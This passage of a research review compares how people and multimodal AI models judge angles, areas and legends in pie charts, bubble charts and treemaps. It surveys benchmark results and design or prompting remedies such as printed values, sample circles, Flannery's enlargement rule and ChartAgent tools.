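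An angle scene has 3 to 23 angles, each made of two lines and a small red arc that marks which side to judge. The angles run from 5 to 355 degrees and differ by at least 5 degrees. A size scene has 4 to 13 shapes of one kind. The researchers drew three versions of each scene, one plain, one with the relevant regions in light grey, and one with faint grid lines behind it. The geometry and the question stay the same across versions, so a change in accuracy must come from the added marks.

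Few rankings were entirely correct, with no model getting more than 16% right on the plain angle scenes, so the researchers also measured pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that a ranking puts in the right order. Guessing gives 50%. The table also gives the rate of wrong-side readings, in which a model ranks an angle as if it were 360 degrees minus its true size.

| Model | Angle pairs, plain | Angle pairs, shaded | Wrong-side readings, plain | Wrong-side readings, shaded | Size pairs, plain | Size pairs, shaded |
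|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 88.5% | 90.9% | 3.3% | 1.7% | 96.8% | 97.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 80.1% | 80.5% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 96.2% | 96.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.4% | 85.2% | 18.4% | 8.5% | 95.3% | 96.2% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 69.2% | 76.1% | 23.9% | 13.1% | 91.1% | 93.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 59.7% | 68.0% | 31.6% | 27.9% | 92.4% | 93.2% |

In one case, Claude read an angle of 351 degrees as about 10 degrees on the plain image and about 350 on the shaded one. Both readings are accurate to within a degree or so, but the first is of the 9-degree gap on the other side of the lines. Shading roughly halved the number of these wrong-side readings for Claude, Gemini and InternVL. It made no difference for GPT-5.4 mini, whose ranking of angles also barely improved.

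Qwen's results fit this explanation less well. Shading raised its pairwise accuracy by more than 8 points, but its wrong-side readings fell by fewer than 4, so the grey wedge probably also helped in another way, perhaps by adding an area to compare. Qwen's figures are also the least reliable, because the count of wrong-side readings covers only scenes for which a model gave a complete ranking both times, and Qwen did so for 95 of the 200.

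People also read the wrong side of an angle, as Skau and Kosara's participants did on the charts made of two bare lines. Both people and models make this error often when only lines and a small mark indicate the region, and less often when the region is filled. It is the best candidate for a shared cause, although Skau and Kosara's participants may have misread the arrows instead. An ordinary pie chart already fills its slices, which should make the error less common for both. Wrong-side readings could still explain why some models are less accurate on slices above one half, but He and colleagues did not test that.

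The models had much less trouble with sizes, except when they were nearly equal. Each shape's width was between 10% and 95% of a fixed maximum. When two widths differed by less than 10 percentage points, the models ordered them correctly between 67.5% (InternVL) and 82.2% (Claude) of the time. When they differed by 20 points or more, all five models were right at least 97.5% of the time. Shading helped most with the pairs closest in size. Grid lines raised the share of fully correct size rankings by 2 to 8 points, but raised pairwise accuracy by less than one point.

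People also confuse sizes that are nearly equal. Weber's law predicts that they will find widths of 10 and 15 easy to tell apart and widths of 90 and 95 hard. The published results group pairs by absolute difference, which puts both of these pairs in the same group, so they cannot show whether the models follow Weber's law. Rankings cannot reveal compression either, because a reader who underestimates large shapes would still put them in the right order. And since all the shapes in a scene have the same proportions, a model could rank them by width without judging area.

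The researchers' wider claim, that models see the marks well and only lose track of them, has weaker support than the shading results. It comes partly from a counting test. Claude counted all the shapes in a scene correctly 96.5% of the time and classified a single cropped shape correctly 95.9% of the time, but counted the shapes of one class correctly in only 72% of scenes. The researchers infer that most counting errors did not come from misreading individual shapes, but misreadings alone could account for the 72%. A scene had 19 shapes on average, about three of them from the class in question. With a 4.1% chance of misreading each shape, a model would get about 45% of such scenes entirely right if it could misread all 19, and about 87% if it could misread only the three. The 72% lies between these figures.

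Kanade and Ganu offer a related explanation, that models give too little attention to the relevant region. In Phi-4-Multimodal, a small open model, the shapes to be counted received only 9.8% of the attention in the part that processes images. That part normally processes the picture before the question comes in, so it can't direct attention to shapes based on the question. The 9.8% also means little unless we know how much of the image the shapes covered. If they covered a tenth of it, evenly spread attention would give about the same result.

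### Matching a mark to the legend

Many pie charts identify their slices by colour and name them in a separate legend. *LegendBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested each step of using such a legend on seven types of chart, including pies, bars and heatmaps. Separate questions covered what the legend shows (for example, which colour stands for "Grade 3"), which mark belongs to an entry, and what value that mark has.

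| Model | Reads the legend | Matches entry to mark | Gives the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.1% | 84.4% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 86.2% | 69.0% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.8% | 75.2% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 76.8% | 61.5% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.5% | 52.9% | 43.6% |

Every model in the table lost accuracy at each step, but the models differed in how much they lost at each. A model that picks the wrong mark will usually give the wrong value, so dividing the last column by the one before it estimates how often a model read the value correctly once it had the right mark. The estimate is rough because the questions differ between columns. It is about 93% for GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.6 Sol, so they lost more accuracy before this step than in it. It is about 63% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which resembles the bar-chart errors in which a model used the right region but gave the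 wrong value.

*LegendBench* also reports how often a model got every question in a linked series right. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 52% of series, although it answered 84% of the individual questions correctly. Zhang, Tang and colleagues conclude that correct answers often hide failures at earlier steps. But we should expect a low score when a model has to answer three or four questions correctly in a row. If the model's errors were independent, its accuracy on the separate steps would give a score between 45% and 57%.

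On tasks that involve matching a legend to the parts of a bar, pie or area chart, Qwen3.5-27B scored 80% when colour distinguished the parts and 50% when textures such as hatching or dots did. Using both gave 72%. Matching a legend doesn't involve judging an angle, but a model that picks the wrong slice will give the wrong share even if it measures that slice accurately.

Models also take shortcuts that involve no measuring. Designers often list legend entries in the same order as the marks, so a model can answer a question about rank from an entry's place in the legend. Zhang, Tang and colleagues rotated the order of the entries without changing the rest of the chart. Qwen3.5-27B was right 58% of the time when the entry's place matched its true rank and 30% of the time when it didn't. In the mismatched charts, 36% of its answers gave the entry's place in the legend instead.

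GPT-4.1 mini had a similar problem when the colours of two legend entries were swapped. It switched to the new correct answer only 31% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol switched 80% of the time. When only the legend's appearance changed, GPT-4.1 mini kept a correct answer 61% of the time. When the legend was missing and the question had no answer, GPT-5.6 Sol declined to answer in 95% of cases and GPT-4.1 mini in 4%. A wrong value from an older model may therefore not come from measuring the chart at all.

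People also answer for the wrong part, as some participants in Kosara's 2019 study seem to have done. Whether they do so for the same reasons as models is unknown, because *LegendBench* has no human scores for these steps. *LegendBench* also leaves out the legend that matters most for a bubble chart, the sample circles that show which area stands for which value. Its closest test is the colour bar of a heatmap, which also requires a reader to place a mark between known values. The best evidence on size legends is still Mukherjee and colleagues' *EncQA*. All the models did badly there, but the charts did not separate the difficulty of reading the legend from that of judging area.

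### Putting the size into a number

Even when a model has measured the right mark, its training data may bias it towards certain numbers. Models and people both tend to give round values. People probably do so because it makes estimating easier, while models may do so because round numbers are common in text or because of the format the prompt asks for.

Small numbers are also far more common in text than large ones. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, counted six million whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 in web documents and found that a number ten times as large appears about a sixth as often. According to some theories of perception, brains represent amounts on a compressed scale because small amounts are more common in the world and such a scale devotes more of a limited capacity to them. Cacioli asked whether language models, which learn from a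 similar mix of numbers but have no biological limits, also develop a compressed scale.

Each layer of a language model turns a number in a sentence into a long list of values. Cacioli measured how far apart these lists were for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. Inside three text models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the distances were closer to a logarithmic scale, where 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 200, than to an even one.

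The models' behaviour was less uniform. Cacioli asked them to compare amounts in different formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama's accuracy rose from 75% when one amount was 5% larger than the other to 89% when it was three times as large. He then calculated the Weber fraction, the relative difference a reader needs to tell two amounts apart. It was 0.20 for Llama and 0.18 for Qwen, within the human range of 0.10 to 0.25, though both estimates are very uncertain. For Mistral it was 0.53. Mistral could not even pick the larger of two numbers written in digits, although its internal scale was just as logarithmic.

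Cacioli also pushed the internal lists along the direction that separates small numbers from large ones. In an early layer of Llama, this changed the model's comparisons about four times as much as a push in a random direction. In the later layer where the logarithmic scale was clearest, it changed them hardly more than a random push. The model may therefore not use the logarithmic scale when it compares amounts.

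A logarithmic internal scale doesn't by itself make large amounts seem too small, although it resembles the human tendency to underestimate differences in area. The marks on a slide rule are logarithmic, but the rule gives correct answers because the printed numbers match the spacing. A logarithmic scale produces random error that grows in proportion to the amount, rather than a consistent bias. A power-law exponent below 1 would require the model to convert its internal scale back into digits incorrectly. GPT-5.5's exponents for lengths, angles and areas are all close to 1 and show no sign of that.

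Cacioli used no images and only small models, so the link to charts is untested. But the study suggests a test to apply to the size estimates that Yang and Chen collected from GPT-5.5. If a logarithmic scale affects the model's answers, their scatter should grow in proportion to the size of the shape, even where their average is correct.

### Compression, anchors and competing cues

There is no good evidence that current models compress area as people do, but only GPT-5.5 has been tested in a way that could detect it.

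Whether models use anchors as people do is less clear. People seem to see the quarters of a pie without help, but a result from *Diagnosing the Reference Gap* hints that models are worse at supplying such landmarks for themselves. Five models had to rank up to 18 clock faces in each scene by the time they showed. Every face had twelve tick marks, but the number of numerals varied. The models ranked 23.9% of the scenes correctly with no numerals, 25.3% with only the 6 and the 12, 31.8% with the four quarter-hour numerals, and 38.0% with all twelve.

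A clock has two hands and a label for morning or afternoon, so it is only loosely comparable to a pie. A direct test would repeat Bailey and Gleicher's experiment with models to see whether their errors also shrink near a quarter and a half, but nobody seems to have done this. Frames around bars also give the reader something to compare against, and in Haehn's experiment they affected people and networks differently. In Poonam and colleagues' summary of the scores, frames cut people's typical error from about 15 points to 10, but Haehn and colleagues concluded that frames made the task no easier for the networks. The networks were already off by only about 4 points, so they had less to gain.

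The evidence is weakest on competing cues. Texture next to colour made it harder for Qwen3.5-27B to match legend entries, and the grey fill made it easier for most models to rank angles, but neither test put two measures of size in conflict. Kosara and Skau's pie with an enlarged slice would, because judging that slice by area, arc length or angle gives three different answers.

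## What makes these charts easier to read, for people and for models?

Printing the values on a chart helps people and models a great deal, because a reader who sees "30%" beside a slice doesn't have to estimate its size. Changes meant to help readers estimate more accurately have smaller effects. One such change, enlarging the circles on maps, helps many people but would mislead a model that already judges area correctly.

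### Printed values and tick marks

Students in Siirtola's study ranked parts far more accurately from a table of numbers than from a pie, and models also do better with printed values. In *ChartAgent*, Kaur, Srishankar and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 3,800 questions from ChartBench, a set of charts in 42 styles. It answered 94% correctly when the chart had printed values and 36% when it didn't. The two groups contain different charts, which may explain part of the gap, but GPT-4o's accuracy also fell by about 30 points when Zhang, Yang and colleagues removed the printed numbers from bar charts, line charts and scatter plots without changing the data.

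GPT-4o's 36% score doesn't show that it reads charts worse than people do. Kaur and colleagues accepted only answers within 5% of the true value, so an answer for a 30% slice had to be between 28.5% and 31.5%. People typically miss by about 2 points on an ordinary pie, so many of them would fail too.

With tick marks, readers still have to estimate, but over a shorter distance. In Redmond's study, marks at every tenth helped people read bars, but marks at the quarters did not help significantly. The cyclical power model also predicts that closer marks reduce bias more. With an exponent of 0.7, the largest bias is 2.0 points with anchors at the quarters and 0.8 points with anchors at every tenth. A slice that starts or ends at a mark is also easier to read, so it makes sense to start the most important slice at the top of the pie.

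### Sample circles in the legend

A bubble chart has no rim to mark, so its reference points have to come from the legend. Macmillan and colleagues found that a visible reference circle of any size raised the exponent, so small, medium and large sample circles should all help.

Under the power law, a legend with several circles should also reduce bias. Suppose a bubble stands for 30 million people and the reader has an exponent of 0.8. If the legend shows only a circle for 10 million, the bubble looks like 24.1 million. If the legend also shows circles for 20 and 40 million, the bubble looks like 27.7 million next to the smaller one and 31.8 million next to the larger. The last two errors have opposite signs, so a reader who places the bubble between those two circles will cancel most of the bias. Macmillan and colleagues used one reference at a time, so this is a prediction rather than a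 measured result.

Readers may also misjudge proportional symbols if they don't pay close attention to the legend, according to an online text from Maricopa Community Colleges.

A designer can make the legend easier to use by drawing only a few circle sizes, each for a range of values. Cartographers call this range grading. The reader matches each circle to a sample in the legend instead of estimating its value. This loses detail, because all values in a range look the same. The Maricopa text also advises against range grading when the data vary little, because the jumps in size would exaggerate small differences.

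### Enlarging circles to match what people see

Mapmakers have also tried to correct the bias by drawing large circles bigger than the data require. The cartographer James Flannery, whose experiments on circles began in the 1950s, proposed the best-known rule. An ordinary bubble chart makes each circle's radius proportional to the value raised to the power 0.5. Flannery's rule uses 0.5716 instead, according to the University of Twente's *Graduated Symbol Map*.

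The number follows from his exponent for circles, 0.87. If perceived size grows with area to the power 0.87, then for perceived size to match the value, area has to grow with the value to the power 1/0.87, or about 1.15. The radius then grows with the value to the power 0.5/0.87, or 0.57. A value four times as large gets a radius 2.2 times as large, compared with 2 times under the ordinary rule. Its area is 4.9 times as large but looks 4.0 times as large, because 4.9 to the power 0.87 is 4.0.

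ArcMap, a widely used mapping program, offers the rule as an option. It appears as "appearance compensation" in a 2007 post on the blog Making Maps and as "Flannery Compensation" in the textbook *Spatial Thinking in Planning Practice*. The textbook notes that only some cartographers recommend such an adjustment.

The areas now misstate the data, and the error grows with the range of values. A value 100 times as large gets a circle with 193 times the area. Anyone who measures the circles, or who has learned that area stands for the value, will get the wrong ratio.

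Readers also differ. The table shows how a value four times as large looks to people with different exponents under the two rules.

| Reader's exponent | Ordinary circles | Flannery's circles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 2.2 times as large | 2.5 times |
| 0.70 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 0.80 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| 0.87 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| 0.97 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| 1.00 | 4.0 | 4.9 |

Enlargement brings readers' estimates closer to the true ratio if the exponent is below about 0.93 and moves them further from it if the exponent is higher. With a reference circle in view, average exponents range from 0.80 to 0.97, so enlargement can help or hurt. A good legend reduces the error that enlargement is meant to correct, so a map with both can overcorrect.

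*Perceptual Guidelines for Creating Rectangular Treemaps* (Kong, Heer and Agrawala, 2010) cites the wide variation in individual exponents as a reason to doubt that rescaling areas will help. This doubt seems too strong, because the table shows an improvement for every reader with an exponent up to 0.93. But rescaling does widen the differences between readers. The answers in the table run from 2.2 to 4.0 with ordinary circles and from 2.5 to 4.9 with Flannery's.

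The choice of 0.87 is open to dispute. With Stevens and Guirao's exponent of 0.70 for squares, a value four times as large would need an area 7.2 times as large.

The correction would make GPT-5.5's readings less accurate. Its exponent for area in Yang and Chen's test was close to 1, so it would judge the enlarged circle to be 4.8 or 4.9 times as large and overestimate the value by about a fifth. It could avoid most of this error by comparing each bubble with a sample circle of similar size, if the designer drew the samples by the same rule.

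### Tile shapes in treemaps

A treemap designer can change a tile's proportions but not its area. In *Squarified Treemaps*, Bruls, Huizing and van Wijk (2000) introduced the layout that makes tiles as close to square as possible, to use space efficiently and make the tiles easy to point at. They also assumed that such tiles would be easier to compare, which Kong and colleagues tested.

The researchers showed online participants pairs of rectangles, asked what percentage the smaller was of the larger, and collected 2,600 answers. Each rectangle's longer side was 1, 1.5 or 4.5 times its shorter side. Before taking the logarithm of each miss, they added 1 instead of the usual 1/8, so the typical misses below are 2 to the power of the score, minus 1.

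| Proportions of the two rectangles | Log score | Typical miss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 4.5 | 2.82 | 6.1 |
| 1 and 1.5 | 2.87 | 6.3 |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 2.92 | 6.6 |
| 1 and 4.5 | 3.03 | 7.2 |
| 1 and 1 (two squares) | 3.22 | 8.3 |
| 4.5 and 4.5 | 3.23 | 8.4 |

Two squares were about as hard to compare as two long strips. The strips were hardest to compare when one was horizontal and the other vertical, with a typical error of 9.5 points, compared with 7.6 when both pointed the same way.

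Kong and colleagues still recommend the squarified layout, because it avoids long strips and rarely produces perfect squares. They suggest a layout that aims for 3:2 rectangles but did not test one. The gain would be modest, because the typical error varied by only about 2 points with the shape of the rectangles. It varied by more than 4 points with the true percentage, from 4.7 points at 32% to 9.1 at 58%, which the layout can't change.

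Kong and colleagues also compared treemaps with bars in a grid of small panels, drawing the same data both ways, with 256 to 8,000 values in an image of 600 by 400 pixels. People compared two single values more accurately with bars (a typical error of 9.4 points, against 11.6 with the treemap), though this advantage came mainly from charts with up to about 2,000 values. Above 4,000 values, the treemap was about as accurate and faster, by almost 5 seconds at 8,000 values. People compared whole groups more accurately with the treemap (8.4 points against 11.3), because with bars they had to add up each group in their heads.

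Designers often shade the tiles to show another quantity. In a pilot with 41 people, differences in lightness had no measurable effect on judgements of area, so the shading seems safe for people.

### Making a model write down the data first

A prompt can help a model without any change to the chart. Das, Tarun and Mueller (2025), in *Charts-of-Thought*, prompted models to list a chart's values in a table, sort them, check the table against the picture and correct it, and then answer from the corrected table. They redrew the 12 charts of the Visualization Literacy Assessment Test with new data and asked each of its 53 questions three times with this prompt and three times with a plain one.

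| Model | Correct answers, plain prompt | Correct answers, Charts-of-Thought | Score with guessing penalty, plain | Score with guessing penalty, Charts-of-Thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 34.7 | 42.0 | 23.5 | 35.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 42.7 | 46.7 | 37.7 | 42.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 44.3 | 50.3 | 39.9 | 49.4 |

People averaged 34.7 correct answers on the original test and 28.8 after the penalty. Das and colleagues write that they counted a question only if the model answered it correctly in all three trials. That rule would produce whole numbers, but some scores end in a third or two thirds, so they look like averages over three trials. GPT-5.5 also gained from a similar prompt in Lee, Kim and colleagues' tests, so the effect isn't limited to models of early 2025.

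The new prompt's effect differed by chart. GPT-4.5's accuracy on the bubble chart rose from 43% to 86%, which matches three and six correct answers out of seven. Gemini answered every pie question correctly with both prompts. On the treemap, GPT-4.5 and Gemini did worse with the new prompt. This may be because the model now has to estimate the area of every tile, even for a question about which group a tile belongs to, and any of these estimates could be wrong.

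The model receives the same image with either prompt, so the method can't add visual detail. It may help the model keep track of values it has already read, and the check prompts it to look again. Claude's accuracy at retrieving single values rose from 77% to 100%, which suggests some of its errors under the plain prompt came from answering too quickly. The test is multiple choice, though, so the model can judge a slice a few points too large and still choose the right option. In Das and colleagues' trials of the prompt, removing the instruction to build a table lowered accuracy by 18%, and including the check raised it by 14%.

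### Cropping, zooming and calculating

Many models can now call tools while they reason. The most common tool crops and enlarges part of the image. There is only weak evidence that this helps with charts, though it should help if the model lost detail in a small or crowded one.

Kaur and colleagues tested GPT-4o in the same set-up with and without general-purpose image tools of this kind. The tools added about 3 points overall and 1 point on numeric questions about charts without printed values.

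In *Hierarchical Visual Agent*, Dong, He and colleagues (2026) tested a large Qwen3-VL model on the 1,000 CharXiv questions that require reasoning. Cropping lowered its accuracy, and the option to run code lowered it further.

| Method | All questions | Questions that ask for a value |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in text, no tools | 62.1% | 78.9% |
| With zoom | 58.9% | 77.5% |
| With zoom and code | 50.1% | 72.5% |
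| With zoom and code, under a manager | 64.2% | 78.4% |

In the last row, one copy of the model plans the work and sends each step to another copy, which receives a single image and returns a short result. Dong and colleagues designed it this way because crops and notes pile up in an ordinary conversation and distract the model. This design recovered the lost accuracy and added 2 points overall. Most of the gain came from questions that compare items, where accuracy rose from 54.4% to 59.9%. The model read values no more accurately than it did without tools, so the method seems to improve how it organises its work more than how well it reads the chart.

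Even when a model does better with zoom, the enlarged picture may not be the reason. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) replaced each crop that a model requested with a random piece of the same image. They used images that require attention to fine detail, not charts specifically. On one test, the model DeepEyes scored 83.3% with the crops it requested and 83.8% with random ones, so it gained nothing from seeing the right crop. Another model, Mini-o3, fell from 87.8% to 23.6%. Part of that drop occurred because Mini-o3 kept requesting new crops until it reached its limit, but its accuracy stayed well below normal when the researchers forced it to answer.

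Code can also do the arithmetic that follows a reading. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CharTool*, trained a small model to crop images, calculate with code, or do both. On numeric questions from ChartBench, the starting model scored 48.1%, compared with 52.0% after training with cropping, 45.5% with code and 51.7% with both. On CharXiv, where questions take more steps, code alone raised the score from 31.3% to 40.2%. Calculation helps a model that has read the values correctly, but it can't correct a misread slice. Training itself may account for part of these gains, since the starting model had none of it.

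### Measuring the image

Tools that measure the chart produced much larger gains on pies. ChartAgent, a system by Kaur and colleagues, gives a model tools for particular chart types, including one that separates the slices of a pie and others that locate axes or measure the height of bars. The tools return numbers and pictures of what they found, such as a pie with each slice in its own colour, and the model checks these before using them.

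With GPT-4o as its model, ChartAgent raised accuracy on charts without printed values from 36% to 61%. Accuracy rose from 32% to 94% on ring charts and from 34% to 80% on ordinary pies, but only from 3% to 18% on charts with several rings. Kaur and colleagues note that questions about charts with several rings can be ambiguous because they don't say which total a share refers to. The system received one or two worked examples for some chart types, which may have contributed to the gains. On a separate set of charts chosen to be new to the models, ChartAgent with GPT-4o beat GPT-5 without these tools by more than 10 points.

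These gains are unsurprising because software can measure a pie precisely. A pie with a radius of 200 pixels covers about 125,700 pixels. If a tool misplaces one straight edge of a slice by a full pixel along its whole length, the slice gains or loses about 200 pixels, which changes its share by 0.16 percentage points. People's errors are typically more than ten times as large. The errors that matter come from finding the slice, for example when a label covers it or its colour blends into the background. In a sample of 30 runs, the model rejected the tools' output in half and recovered from the problem in 70% of those.

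A model with such tools no longer judges angle or area, so its accuracy can't show whether it sees them as people do. Cleveland and McGill ruled out improvised rulers for the same reason. Researchers need to turn the tools off to measure a model's perception, but the tools are worth using when only the number matters.

In *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* (2026), a language model reads a short text instead of the image. Software produces the text from the output of visual tools, listing what is in the image and where. Keith-Norambuena grants that a related practice, converting charts into tables before a model sees them, is useful, but he argues that it leaves unexamined the more basic question of which pictures would suit a model. Even if models read charts drawn for people badly, they might read other kinds of pictures well.

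### Which reader each remedy serves

Printed numbers help both people and models, but they replace the judgement of angle or area instead of improving it. Small slices and crowded treemaps also don't have room for them.

A legend with sample circles should also help both people and models. Without one, nobody can convert a bubble's area into a value, however well they judge the area. So far the evidence that such legends help comes from studies of people, and the 2024 models that Mukherjee and colleagues tested did badly even with a size legend. Yang and Chen nevertheless suggest that designers may always need to give GPT-5.5 a colour legend, because it misread colours without one.

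The evidence that tick marks help is stronger for people than for models. The evidence that added numerals help models comes from clock faces. Grey fills and grid lines have helped some models rank angles and sizes.

Flannery's enlargement suits only people who underestimate area. The advice to avoid square tiles is also based only on human judgements, and there is little reason to expect a model that calculates area from the sides to need it.

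Models can read these charts more accurately by writing out the data first or by measuring the image with code. A person could also measure a pie with a protractor, but a printed number would be better for anyone who needs that much precision.
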